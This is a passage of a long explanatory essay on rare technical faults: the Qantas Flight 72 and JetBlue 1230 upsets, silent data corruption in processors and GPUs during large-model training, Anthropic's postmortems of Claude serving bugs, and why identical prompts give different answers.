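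2. When a value from either of the first two units jumped away from the median, the computer kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds it went back to the current average. A short spike was normally over by then.
4. On Flight 72, a second spike was present at exactly that moment. The computer averaged it with the correct value from the other unit, got about 26 degrees, and moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, to push the nose down.

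Having three computers did not help, because they all used the same algorithm. The ATSB considered the algorithm generally very effective, and this was the only known time in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 that its weakness had caused a pitch-down. At that rate, a test programme of 2,000 flight hours would have had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing one. An engineer could have found the weakness on paper by asking what happens if a second spike arrives 1.2 seconds after the first. But according to the ATSB, Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit.

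### A unit that worked normally on the bench

The filter explains why the aircraft reacted to the spikes, but not why the unit sent them. Engineers ran the unit through its functional tests, varied the temperature and vibration, and exposed it to electromagnetic interference, but it never reproduced the spikes.

The ATSB knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of this model's operation, or about one in 43 million hours. Two involved the same unit, which had sent similar spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006 and had gone back into service. The third came in December 2008, in a different unit on another Qantas A330. Neither the 2006 failure nor the December 2008 one caused a pitch-down.

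The accident unit's two failures were 25 months apart. If the aircraft flew about 4,000 hours a year, that is roughly one failure in 8,000 hours. A 1,000-hour bench test would have had about a 12% chance of catching another failure, even if it reproduced every relevant flight condition. By the updating rule, the clean tests gave almost no reason to exclude the unit.

The recorder gave much better evidence because it had captured the failure itself. Many measurements from one unit had spikes, while the other two units sent steady values. A broken angle-of-attack sensor could not have corrupted the altitude data as well, and a fault in a flight-control computer could not have put false values on the captain's display. Investigators could therefore attribute the false data to the unit with the spikes without seeing it fail on the bench.

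The size of the spikes also suggested where in the unit the error arose. Each message from an ADIRU contains a number and a label identifying what the number measures. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The message format allows altitudes up to 131,072 feet and angles up to 180 degrees. An altitude of 37,000 feet is about 28% of its range, so if it were labelled as an angle, it would read as the same fraction of 180 degrees, which is 50.8 degrees. The recorder, which stored the angle in steps of about 0.7 degrees, showed spikes of 50.6 degrees. This match is evidence for mislabelling in particular, because an unspecified electronics fault could have produced almost any wrong number.

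### Six unlikely triggers and one that nobody could rate

Investigators still had to explain why the processor mixed up its labels. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, physical conditions such as temperature or vibration, and electromagnetic interference from inside or outside the aircraft. A naval radio station near Learmonth, the airport where Flight 72 landed, attracted particular suspicion because all three failures had happened off Western Australia. Based on several kinds of evidence, the ATSB found each of these triggers unlikely.

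The last candidate was a single-event effect, a disturbance caused by one high-energy particle striking a chip. Cosmic rays produce these particles, which are much more common at cruising altitude than on the ground, in the atmosphere. If the particle flips a stored bit, engineers call it a single-event upset, whether or not the aircraft moves. The flip does no permanent damage and disappears when the computer overwrites the bit.

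The ATSB found that the model of ADIRU on Flight 72 was susceptible to single-event effects, but that there was too little evidence to determine whether one had been involved. STCE's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre, overstates the ATSB's certainty by saying it considered such an effect extremely unlikely.

The ATSB concluded that some rare type of trigger had probably acted on hardware with a marginal weakness. It did not declare a particle strike the cause just because it had found every other candidate unlikely. The repeat failure of one unit supports the idea of a weakness. If 1,000 units had been in service and all were equally prone to the problem, the chance that two of three failures would involve the same unit would have been about 3 in 1,000. A unit with such a weakness can pass all its tests, as some faulty processors in data centres do.

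### What the recorder showed in 2025

The second upset injured fewer people but affected far more aircraft. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries.

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's report to the US Federal Aviation Administration. JetBlue's technical staff used the flight recorder data to trace the upset to ELAC 2, one of two elevator and aileron computers that help control pitch and roll. The autopilot stayed on throughout. Mechanics replaced ELAC 2, and the system then passed its test.

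French investigators at the BEA posted a brief summary, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, based on what the American authorities had told them. According to the summary, the uncontrolled movement lasted about four to five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching between ELACs. This helps establish when the aircraft pitched down, but not whether a fault in the computer caused the switch or the switch caused the fault.

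After analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data on which the flight controls depend. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent to airlines that day, located the vulnerability in ELAC B hardware running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus said that earlier versions for this hardware were not affected.

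The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the change compulsory but described the cause more cautiously. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention the sun or radiation. Aircraft without the change could make up to three short flights, without passengers, to reach a maintenance base. According to Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 of the about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change on 1 December.

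### A bit flip inferred by elimination

Airbus reached its explanation by elimination. According to STCE, engineers ran possible scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out all except a single-event upset.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the mislabelled data on Flight 72. A bit flip can corrupt almost any value at almost any moment and then disappear, so it is compatible with nearly every unexplained computer failure. It will usually remain possible after other explanations have been ruled out, whether or not it is true. Leveson and Turner made a similar point about the Therac-25, whose maker could always attribute a software error to a momentary hardware failure.

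The strongest rival explanation is an ordinary timing bug in L104, perhaps one that takes effect only when control switches between computers. Such a bug would need no particle, and a simulator could easily miss it, as AECL's tests missed the Therac-25's editing bug. Airbus has not published which scenarios it simulated or how many times it ran them, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the elimination was.

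A particle strike alone also does not explain why the software version mattered. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) wrote that he could see how software makes a computer more resilient to such strikes, but not how it could make one more susceptible, except by removing code that had protected an earlier version. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who has worked on flight software, offers the guess that the new version added a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check and that the software did not protect well enough.

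His account of the usual protections makes the guess plausible. Airliners rarely use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, slower and need more power. Many use memory that corrects single flipped bits, but this does not protect values inside the processor. The main defence is redundancy, in which several channels make the same calculation and outvote one whose result differs. Software can add another layer. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect this and restore it from the others. If a new function had neither redundant channels nor this kind of software protection, a single flipped bit could change what it did.

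### Whether the sun was to blame

Scientists soon questioned the reference to intense solar radiation. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer wrote that the aircraft would have experienced only normal radiation for its altitude on 30 October. On 11 November, a solar event briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times the normal level. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, pointed out that there were no known ELAC upsets during that storm, although airlines were still flying with L104.

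The first objection rules out a solar storm as the trigger on 30 October, but not a particle strike. STCE cites an estimate that, at the peak of the November storm, about 60 bits per gigabyte of aircraft memory could flip each hour. Dividing by ten gives roughly six on an ordinary day. Suppose each ELAC had one megabyte of exposed memory (an invented figure) and 6,000 aircraft, with two ELACs each, flew eight hours a day. Nearly 600 bits would then flip across the fleet daily without any solar storm. Nearly all of these flips must be harmless, or upsets would be common. Daniels also suspects that flips occur quite often and that most avionics tolerate them. It is therefore more useful to ask why the aircraft reacted than why a particle struck that day.

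The lack of upsets across the fleet in November is even weaker evidence against radiation. Suppose airlines had flown with L104 for six months, or about 4,400 hours, and the storm multiplied radiation by ten for three hours. The fleet would have taken as many particle strikes during the storm as in 30 ordinary hours. If the normal rate was one dangerous upset in six months, the chance of seeing another during the storm was below 1%. The lack of upsets could count against radiation only if the storm had been much longer or stronger, or if dangerous bit flips were much more frequent.

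The official investigation has not yet settled the matter. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces the preliminary findings that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released in January 2026. Engineers examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, with NTSB investigators present, and sent other components to their makers, but the text gives no results from these examinations. It reports Airbus's concern that the design of the ELAC software may have contributed, and does not mention radiation. It describes the investigation as ongoing. In May 2026, Daniels wrote that Airbus had released no further information.

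EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still calls the malfunction a possible contributing factor.

Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot problem across its fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Their lawyers contrast the radiation explanation with the French reference to a switch between ELACs, but the two accounts are compatible, because a bit flip could have caused the switch. The alleged earlier glitches, if real, would be more informative, because repeated faults of the same kind would suggest an ordinary defect and give engineers more than one recording to study.

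Until the NTSB publishes more, there is strong evidence that ELAC 2 was involved, reasonably good evidence that L104 had a dangerous weakness, and only weak evidence that a particle triggered that weakness on this flight.

### Stopping the trigger or tolerating it

Airbus acted in both cases without being certain of the trigger. After Flight 72 it redesigned the algorithm that processed the angle of attack, and the maker of the ADIRU modified the unit at Airbus's request.

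| Change | Would it prevent the trigger? | What it does if the trigger occurs |
|---|---|---|
| New angle-of-attack algorithm on the A330 and A340 | No | Stops spikes of this kind from causing a nose-down command |
| Modified ADIRU | Probably not, since nobody knows the trigger | Makes the unit better at detecting errors in the data it sends |
| Return from L104 to L103+ on the A320 | No, if a particle was responsible; yes, if it was a bug found only in L104 | According to Airbus, the older software is not vulnerable |

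The strongest reason to make such a change early is that it works for every cause investigators still consider credible. On the A330, bad data had to pass through the algorithm before it could move the elevators, so the new algorithm protects against spikes of this kind whether a particle, a weak component or interference produced them. NASA's engineers had similarly observed that a brake override that cuts a car's engine power protects the driver against many causes of an open throttle.

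The return to L103+ covers fewer possible causes. It should help if L104 tolerated bit flips badly or had a timing bug unrelated to radiation. It would not help if the cause was a hardware defect in that particular ELAC, a false input from elsewhere in the aircraft, or a bug that L103+ shares. Airbus and the regulators could still justify the change without first ruling out those possibilities, as long as the evidence against L104 was strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of removing it.

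That cost was modest compared with the possible harm, the structural failure of an airliner full of people. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft, or 18,000 hours for 6,000 aircraft, and the cancelled flights added to the cost. Even a one-in-ten chance that L104 was responsible would have justified an immediate change, though it would be far too low to support a public statement that L104 caused the upset.

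A precaution can also create a hazard. A filter that rejects high angles too readily could delay the protection against a real stall. Airbus's alert lists L104 as supporting "Safety Beyond Standard", so airlines may have lost a safety improvement when they returned to L103+. But L103+ had already been in service, whereas a hurried correction to L104 would have been a new version with no failure-free hours.

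### What a successful remedy leaves unproved

If no A320 pitches down again, this will be weak evidence about the cause for a long time. Suppose such an upset happens once in 10 million flight hours. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, they fly about 17.5 million hours a year. By the rule of three, they would need 30 million hours without another upset, or about 20 months, to show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Even then, airlines would know only that removing L104 had helped, not whether the cause was a bit flip or a timing bug.

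What engineers should check on other aircraft depends on what the weakness was. If it was poor tolerance of bit flips, they should look for unprotected values in other flight computers. If it was a timing error during a switch, they should look at how other systems pass control between computers. Closing the question because the A320 is flying safely would leave them without a reason to do either.

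A remedy that tolerates a fault may also protect against only one of the ways the fault can cause harm. The new algorithm on the A330 stops false angle-of-attack data from pushing the nose down, but an ADIRU with the same weakness could still send a false airspeed or altitude to the pilots. On Flight 72, the crew received false stall and overspeed warnings, and the aircraft pitched down violently. Modifying the ADIRU itself therefore added a useful second defence, though this change was also designed without knowing the trigger.

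Engineers can test whether a system tolerates a fault, even without knowing the fault's cause, by introducing it deliberately. Flipping bits is the right way to test a claim that an aircraft will remain safe when a bit flips, though such tests could not show what caused the Therac-25 or Camry accidents.

EASA's July directive allows airlines to install later ELAC versions that Airbus has approved. To test one, engineers could replay the recorded flight, flip bits during the replay, and check that the elevators stay under control. They could not test every case, because one megabyte contains more than eight million bits and each could flip at any moment in flight. The rest of the assurance has to come from the design, for example from showing that no single corrupted value can move an elevator without a second channel checking it.

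## Processors that pass their tests and still compute wrongly

Some processors have a permanent defect that makes them produce occasional wrong results for months or years, whereas a particle that flips a bit in an aircraft's computer does the chip no lasting harm. Engineers use the term silent data corruption when a processor or memory gives a wrong result without raising an error signal. The software continues with the wrong result, and any failure that follows usually looks like a software bug.

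The defect may affect only a tiny part of what the chip does. An electrical signal has to get through a chain of transistors between one tick of the processor's clock and the next. If one transistor is slightly weak, the signal can arrive late, and the chip reads a 0 where there should be a 1. The error appears only in instructions that use that chain, and often only with numbers that send a signal along its full length. Heat or a lower voltage can slow the signal further. A core, one of the independent calculating units in a processor, may therefore do almost everything correctly but get one kind of multiplication wrong when the machine is hot.

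Two papers made the problem widely known. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook, now Meta. Earlier studies, which injected artificial errors, had suggested a rate of about one in a million.

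Manufacturers test their chips, but any test runs for a limited time and covers only some instructions and input values, and a chip can weaken after passing. Error-correcting memory does not catch mistakes in arithmetic.

### The core that returned zero

Meta's example began with missing files. The company stored files in compressed form and unpacked them on a large cluster of machines. Before unpacking a file, the program calculated its size, which involved raising a number to a power, and skipped the file if the size was zero. Sometimes it calculated a size of zero for a file that had contents, so it never wrote that file to the output database.

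Engineers turned on logging at every step on all the machines and traced the losses to one of them, whose own system logs were clean. They reduced the job until it ran on that machine alone, but it failed only now and then because it ran several threads (parallel streams of instructions). With a single thread, it failed consistently. On core 59, the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ came out as 0 every time instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵², but for 1.1¹⁰⁷ it gave 32,809 instead of 26,854.

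The engineers then worked down from the programming language to the processor's own instructions. They cut 430,000 lines of machine-level code to 60 that still produced the error. With this short test they found more defective machines.

A health check that computed 1.1⁵² on core 59 would have passed. The engineers had almost no chance of detecting the fault until they knew which core and which numbers to test, after which they were almost certain to detect it. AECL's engineers similarly failed to reproduce the Therac-25 fault until Fritz Hager told them how fast to type.

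### Ten thousand chips for weeks at a time

Training a large language model occupies thousands of GPUs (chips that calculate in parallel) for weeks or months, so even a very rare defect is likely to turn up somewhere. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. According to Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Meta attributed six of its interruptions to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it had one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six include only corruption that stopped the job and that engineers traced.

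ByteDance published better field data on its own systems in July 2026. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training. That is one incident every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, close to Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so counting visible failures alone would have given an estimate of one incident every seven weeks.

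Tests before deployment cannot catch most of these defects. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. These tests had caught a quarter of the defects, while 40% appeared about a year into service. The researchers attribute the later defects to ageing and cite the chip vendor's analysis, which suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

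Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults. The tests took hours and detected faults in two of the machines. An earlier study had put the tests' detection rate at about 70%, but these eight machines had already passed strict stress tests before entering service. Screening removes the defects it can detect, so the same kind of test is much less likely to detect faults in the machines that remain. If a developer thinks a GPU in service has a 30% chance of being faulty, and the vendor's tests have a 25% chance of detecting a fault, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault only to 24%.

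Restarting a machine before testing it can make a fault harder to detect. The diagnostic tool reported a memory fault in one of ByteDance's GPUs. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test, but the same fault came back a month later.

### Fifteen faulty machines and fifteen sound ones

Most earlier research had injected artificial errors into healthy hardware. Ma and colleagues instead compared 15 machines that had passed a cloud provider's tests with 15 that had failed because of silent corruption. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation and confirmed that all the healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference on a faulty machine came from its hardware.

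They trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy machine at the same time. To measure errors in intermediate results, they overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy machine's after each block of calculation, so that errors could not build up. To measure errors in the gradient, the corrections that training applies to the model at each step, they copied only the model's weights (the numbers it learns) from the healthy machine to the faulty one after each step. In the last experiments they let the errors build up.

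| What they compared | What they found on the faulty machines |
|---|---|
| Intermediate results | Up to about 3% of values wrong in one type of calculation; no errors at all on three machines in this test |
| Gradient at a single step | Error never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size |
| Loss during training from scratch | Practically identical to the healthy machine's |
| Final weights | Drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's |
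| Accuracy after further training on question-answering tasks | Mostly similar, but zero on one task for one machine |

The errors came in bursts. One machine worked perfectly for about 450 training steps before its weights began to drift. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most of the machines, although their error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only start the divergence, and that the training process itself then increases it. In the question-answering tasks, the models' answers differed from those of the model trained on the healthy machine no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently.

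The one bad result shows that corruption can be harmful. The loss on that machine jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question in the task wrong, while the model trained on the healthy machine got 91% right. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, so the models had time to recover.

Closer monitoring also reduced the number of errors. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after every block, but made them at every step when they compared only once per step. They think the extra checks left the processors less busy. Zheng and colleagues found that detailed monitoring lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs. Adding instruments to detect such a fault may therefore make it harder to detect.

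### Why a normal loss curve is weak evidence

The loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data, and engineers watch it fall during training. Because it averages over a vast number of predictions, it can hide many errors. One of the faulty machines in Ma's study persistently corrupted intermediate results and gradients, but its loss matched the healthy machine's throughout.

Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% in one training run and by 10% in another. The loss initially differed from normal by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Monitoring the loss and gradient size would have caught 25% of the defective GPUs confirmed at ByteDance. A normal loss curve should therefore reduce suspicion of the hardware only slightly, about as much as passing the vendor's tests does.

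A normal training curve is somewhat better evidence that no corruption has ruined the model, but not that the model behaves well on rare inputs, because these hardly affect the average. The size of an error is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

An abnormal curve doesn't prove a hardware fault either, since bad data, software bugs and unstable training settings also cause sudden jumps. At ByteDance, engineers restarted one job ten times from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The first two runs had similar jumps, which could easily have been mistaken for a reproducible software bug, but the next two were clean. Six of the ten runs went wrong, and later jumps came at quite different steps from the first ones. The engineers suspected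 the hardware and took the affected machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

### Four ways to check the hardware

Repeated screening is the simplest method. Dixit and colleagues describe testing machines while they are idle for maintenance, taking each one out of service at regular intervals to test it, or running very short tests alongside real work. Screening can find a defect before it affects anything important, but the tests may never use the numbers that trigger the defect.

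Rerunning the actual job avoids this problem. ByteDance's SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built, splits a cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares compact fingerprints of their results. This works only if healthy machines produce identical results, which they normally don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends on the order of addition, and GPUs often vary that order. In one test, changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. ByteDance therefore uses a fixed order of operations in all its training, which doesn't measurably slow it down.

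SDCHunter covered every confirmed defective GPU in ByteDance's production data, but a GPU whose fault never reappeared in a replay might never be confirmed. SDCHunter also found 91% of artificially injected faults, but those may not resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips, a common choice for injected errors, made up only a minority of the bit-flip patterns that faults produced in simulations of a GPU's circuits.

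Redundant calculation is the main defence in aircraft computers, but repeating every calculation roughly doubles the computation. Training software already repeats some calculations to save memory, and Lei and colleagues compare the two results with little extra computation. The repeat runs on the same GPU, so this method catches an error only if it differs between the two runs. It would have missed the fault in Core 59, which would have returned zero both times.

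Checksums can detect errors in multiplying two tables of numbers, the main operation in training. For example, multiplying the row (2, 3) by a table with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) gives (17, 14), which adds up to 31. Adding up each row of the table first gives 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If a faulty chip returns (19, 14), the total is 33 instead of 31. For large tables, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

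Rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on a sound chip, so a threshold loose enough to avoid false alarms misses errors. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable for this reason and recommended recalculation. Lei and colleagues add up the totals at higher precision, before the chip rounds its results, and rerun any suspicious calculation before reporting a fault. For models that calculate in whole numbers, *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a check that avoids rounding, although a fault in the checking calculation can still trigger it.

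| Method | Faults found | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated screening | 2 of 8 faulty machines (Lei and colleagues); 20% to 37.5% of confirmed GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | Hours out of service for a thorough test | Faults that need particular data, or that appear between tests |
| Rerunning on other machines | All confirmed GPUs; 91% of injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) | Under 4% extra running time, plus the machines for the rerun | Faults that do not recur; damage already in the checkpoint; design errors common to all the machines |
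| Redundant calculation | 12 of 18 incidents (Lei and colleagues) | Little where training already repeats the work; otherwise about double | Errors that come out the same twice on one chip; work nobody repeats |
| Checksums | The other 6 incidents, including those found through warnings (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% in production, together with redundant calculation | Errors smaller than the threshold; operations without a checksum; calculations left out of the sample |

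ByteDance kept its overhead to 0.86% by applying checksums to only a sample of calculations. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the program that the checksums did not cover. Lei and colleagues accept that there may be others.

### When a developer may exclude hardware

If a deployed model gives a strange answer, the developer can run the same input through the same weights on other machines, with the same software, settings and random choices. If several of them give exactly the same answer, a defect in the original machine is not needed to explain it, because unrelated defects would almost never produce the same wrong result. Reproducing the answer without the suspect machine is much better evidence against a defect in that machine than a clean hardware test. It does not exclude a design error common to every chip of that type, or a software fault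 such as a compiler error in the serving system.

If the other machines give a normal answer, the fault may be in either the hardware or the software. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a training run at ByteDance that went wrong after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days on repeated experiments without finding the cause, which turned out to be a race condition in the software. Like a hardware defect, it corrupted a few values on one GPU under rare conditions. A mismatch between two runs points to a hardware fault only after the developer has removed ordinary variation and checked for bugs of this kind.

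A normal result from rerunning a job on a suspect machine is weak evidence that the machine is sound. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times under identical settings, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, by the rule of three, a developer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. Zheng and colleagues found defective GPUs that produced an error in as few as one in 100 million replays, and no developer could rerun a job that often.

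Where the failures occur can be more informative. If hundreds of machines produce strange answers equally often, one defective GPU cannot be responsible. But if nearly all the strange answers come from one machine, its hardware is suspect even after it has passed every test.

Excluding the hardware that trained the model is harder. Any damage from training is in the weights, so the model will behave the same way on every sound machine, and reproducing the behaviour on one doesn't show whether the training hardware was faulty. The developer has to replay the training from a checkpoint saved before the corruption could have happened. The developer can usually afford to replay only a short stretch of a large model's training, so checks that ran throughout the original training are valuable even if they covered only part of the computation.

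If models trained on different machines with different random choices all show the same behaviour, hardware corruption is a very poor explanation. If only one model shows it, the cause could be corruption or ordinary variation between runs, and Ma and colleagues found that the two have effects of about the same size. Random arithmetic errors are much more likely to make a model worse in general than to give it a coherent new habit, so initial suspicion of corruption should be low if the behaviour looks purposeful.

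A developer can remove a suspect chip without first establishing whether it is faulty. One GPU at ByteDance triggered six warnings in a month, but the offline tools never reproduced a fault. Removing it would reduce the capacity of a 10,000-GPU job by 0.01%.

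## Claude's degraded answers in 2025 and 2026, traced to deployment

A defective chip can make an AI model's answers worse, but so can faults in the rest of the serving system, the hardware and software that run the trained model and deliver its output. Faults can also lie in the product around the model, which decides what text the model receives and how long it works on a reply. Anthropic, an American AI company, has twice traced complaints about its Claude models to faults outside the chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the bad answers of August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) explains those of March and April 2026. Both are the company's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check most of what they contain because the logs are private.

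### Three serving faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August 2025, three unrelated faults overlapped.

The first sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to machines set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among servers, which unintentionally misrouted far more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so one person could get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

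The second fault corrupted the choice of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model produces one at a time. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and a time-saving optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed new serving software and said it had reversed the change for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours. If this was the same fault, as the dates suggest, it affected Sonnet 4 for another five days.

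The third fault sometimes removed the likeliest token from consideration. It was the hardest to find, partly because an earlier repair had hidden it.

### The workaround that hid another bug

The fault came to light in stages:

1. For each new token, Claude calculates how likely every possible token is. The sampling code then picks one at random from the likeliest.
2. Claude calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Steps that should have agreed on the likeliest token sometimes disagreed, and the token dropped out.
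3. In December 2024, engineers noticed this at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always takes the likeliest token. They added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025, they corrected the mismatch in precision. Believing that they had dealt with the root cause, they removed the workaround.
5. This exposed a different bug, in an operation that finds the top tokens quickly but approximately. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results.

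The engineers had found a real fault that explained the symptom, so removing the workaround was reasonable. But because the workaround suppressed the symptom whatever its cause, eight months without the symptom were no evidence that there was only one fault. The Therac-20's hardware had hidden a software bug in the same way.

Whether the bug appeared also depended on factors that should not have mattered, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Some defective chips are similarly hard to observe because they make fewer errors when engineers monitor them closely.

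### How a degraded system passes its tests

Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and deployed changes to a small group of users first. None of this caught the three faults. Anthropic says this was because it relied too much on noisy tests and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how little such tests could detect. Suppose a system scores 80% on a benchmark when it has no fault, and a fault then affects 0.8% of answers and lowers the score on those answers by 20 points. The average falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of the score (its typical random variation) is about 2.8 points, nearly 18 times the drop.

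| Share of answers affected | Fall in the average | Questions needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| 100% | 20 points | about 80 |

The last column gives the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference between the old and new versions.

Suppose that engineers ask each version 200 questions and raise an alarm if the new one scores so low that a sound system would score that low only 5% of the time. The faulty system would trigger the alarm about 5.4% of the time. A team that thought there was an even chance of this fault should still put the chance at 49.9% if the test raises no alarm.

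Outside trackers face the same problem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one service runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. A one-day change must reach about 13.8% to be statistically significant. With 350 tasks the threshold is 4.8%, and with 1,400 it is 2.3%.

Small tests also produce false alarms. BeInCrypto describes a claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", based on a fall in its accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test called BridgeBench. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that on the six tasks common to both, the scores were 87.6% and 85.4%. His criticism invalidates that evidence, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was working properly.

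Checking for a specific symptom is far more sensitive than monitoring an average. If stray Thai characters appeared in one answer in 10,000 (an invented rate), 30,000 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the rule of three. A fault-free system would hardly ever produce one. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. Engineers could detect the routing fault without scoring any answers, using only a record of which server handled each request.

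A simple test could also have checked for the sampling bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Engineers could give the sampling code a known set of probabilities at every batch size in use and check that the most likely token survives. Debugging conditions might still have hidden the bug, but such a test would have had a much better chance of catching it than a general benchmark. Anthropic's announced remedies put more weight on better benchmarks and on running them continuously on the live system, where they can detect faults such as misrouting.

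### Why identical prompts can give different answers

These faults are harder to find because even a fault-free system often gives different answers to the same prompt. This happens even at temperature zero, where no random choice is left. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces most of the variation to batching.

Horace He and his colleagues at the lab multiplied a single row of numbers on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the row's result changed. To save time, chips add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the order affects the rounding. The team also showed that a common explanation was mostly wrong. It held that rounding errors differ from run to run because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when the team repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times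 on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time.

The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can reverse their ranking, and everything after that point may differ. The researchers gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

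He's team then rewrote the main operations to be batch-invariant, meaning they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

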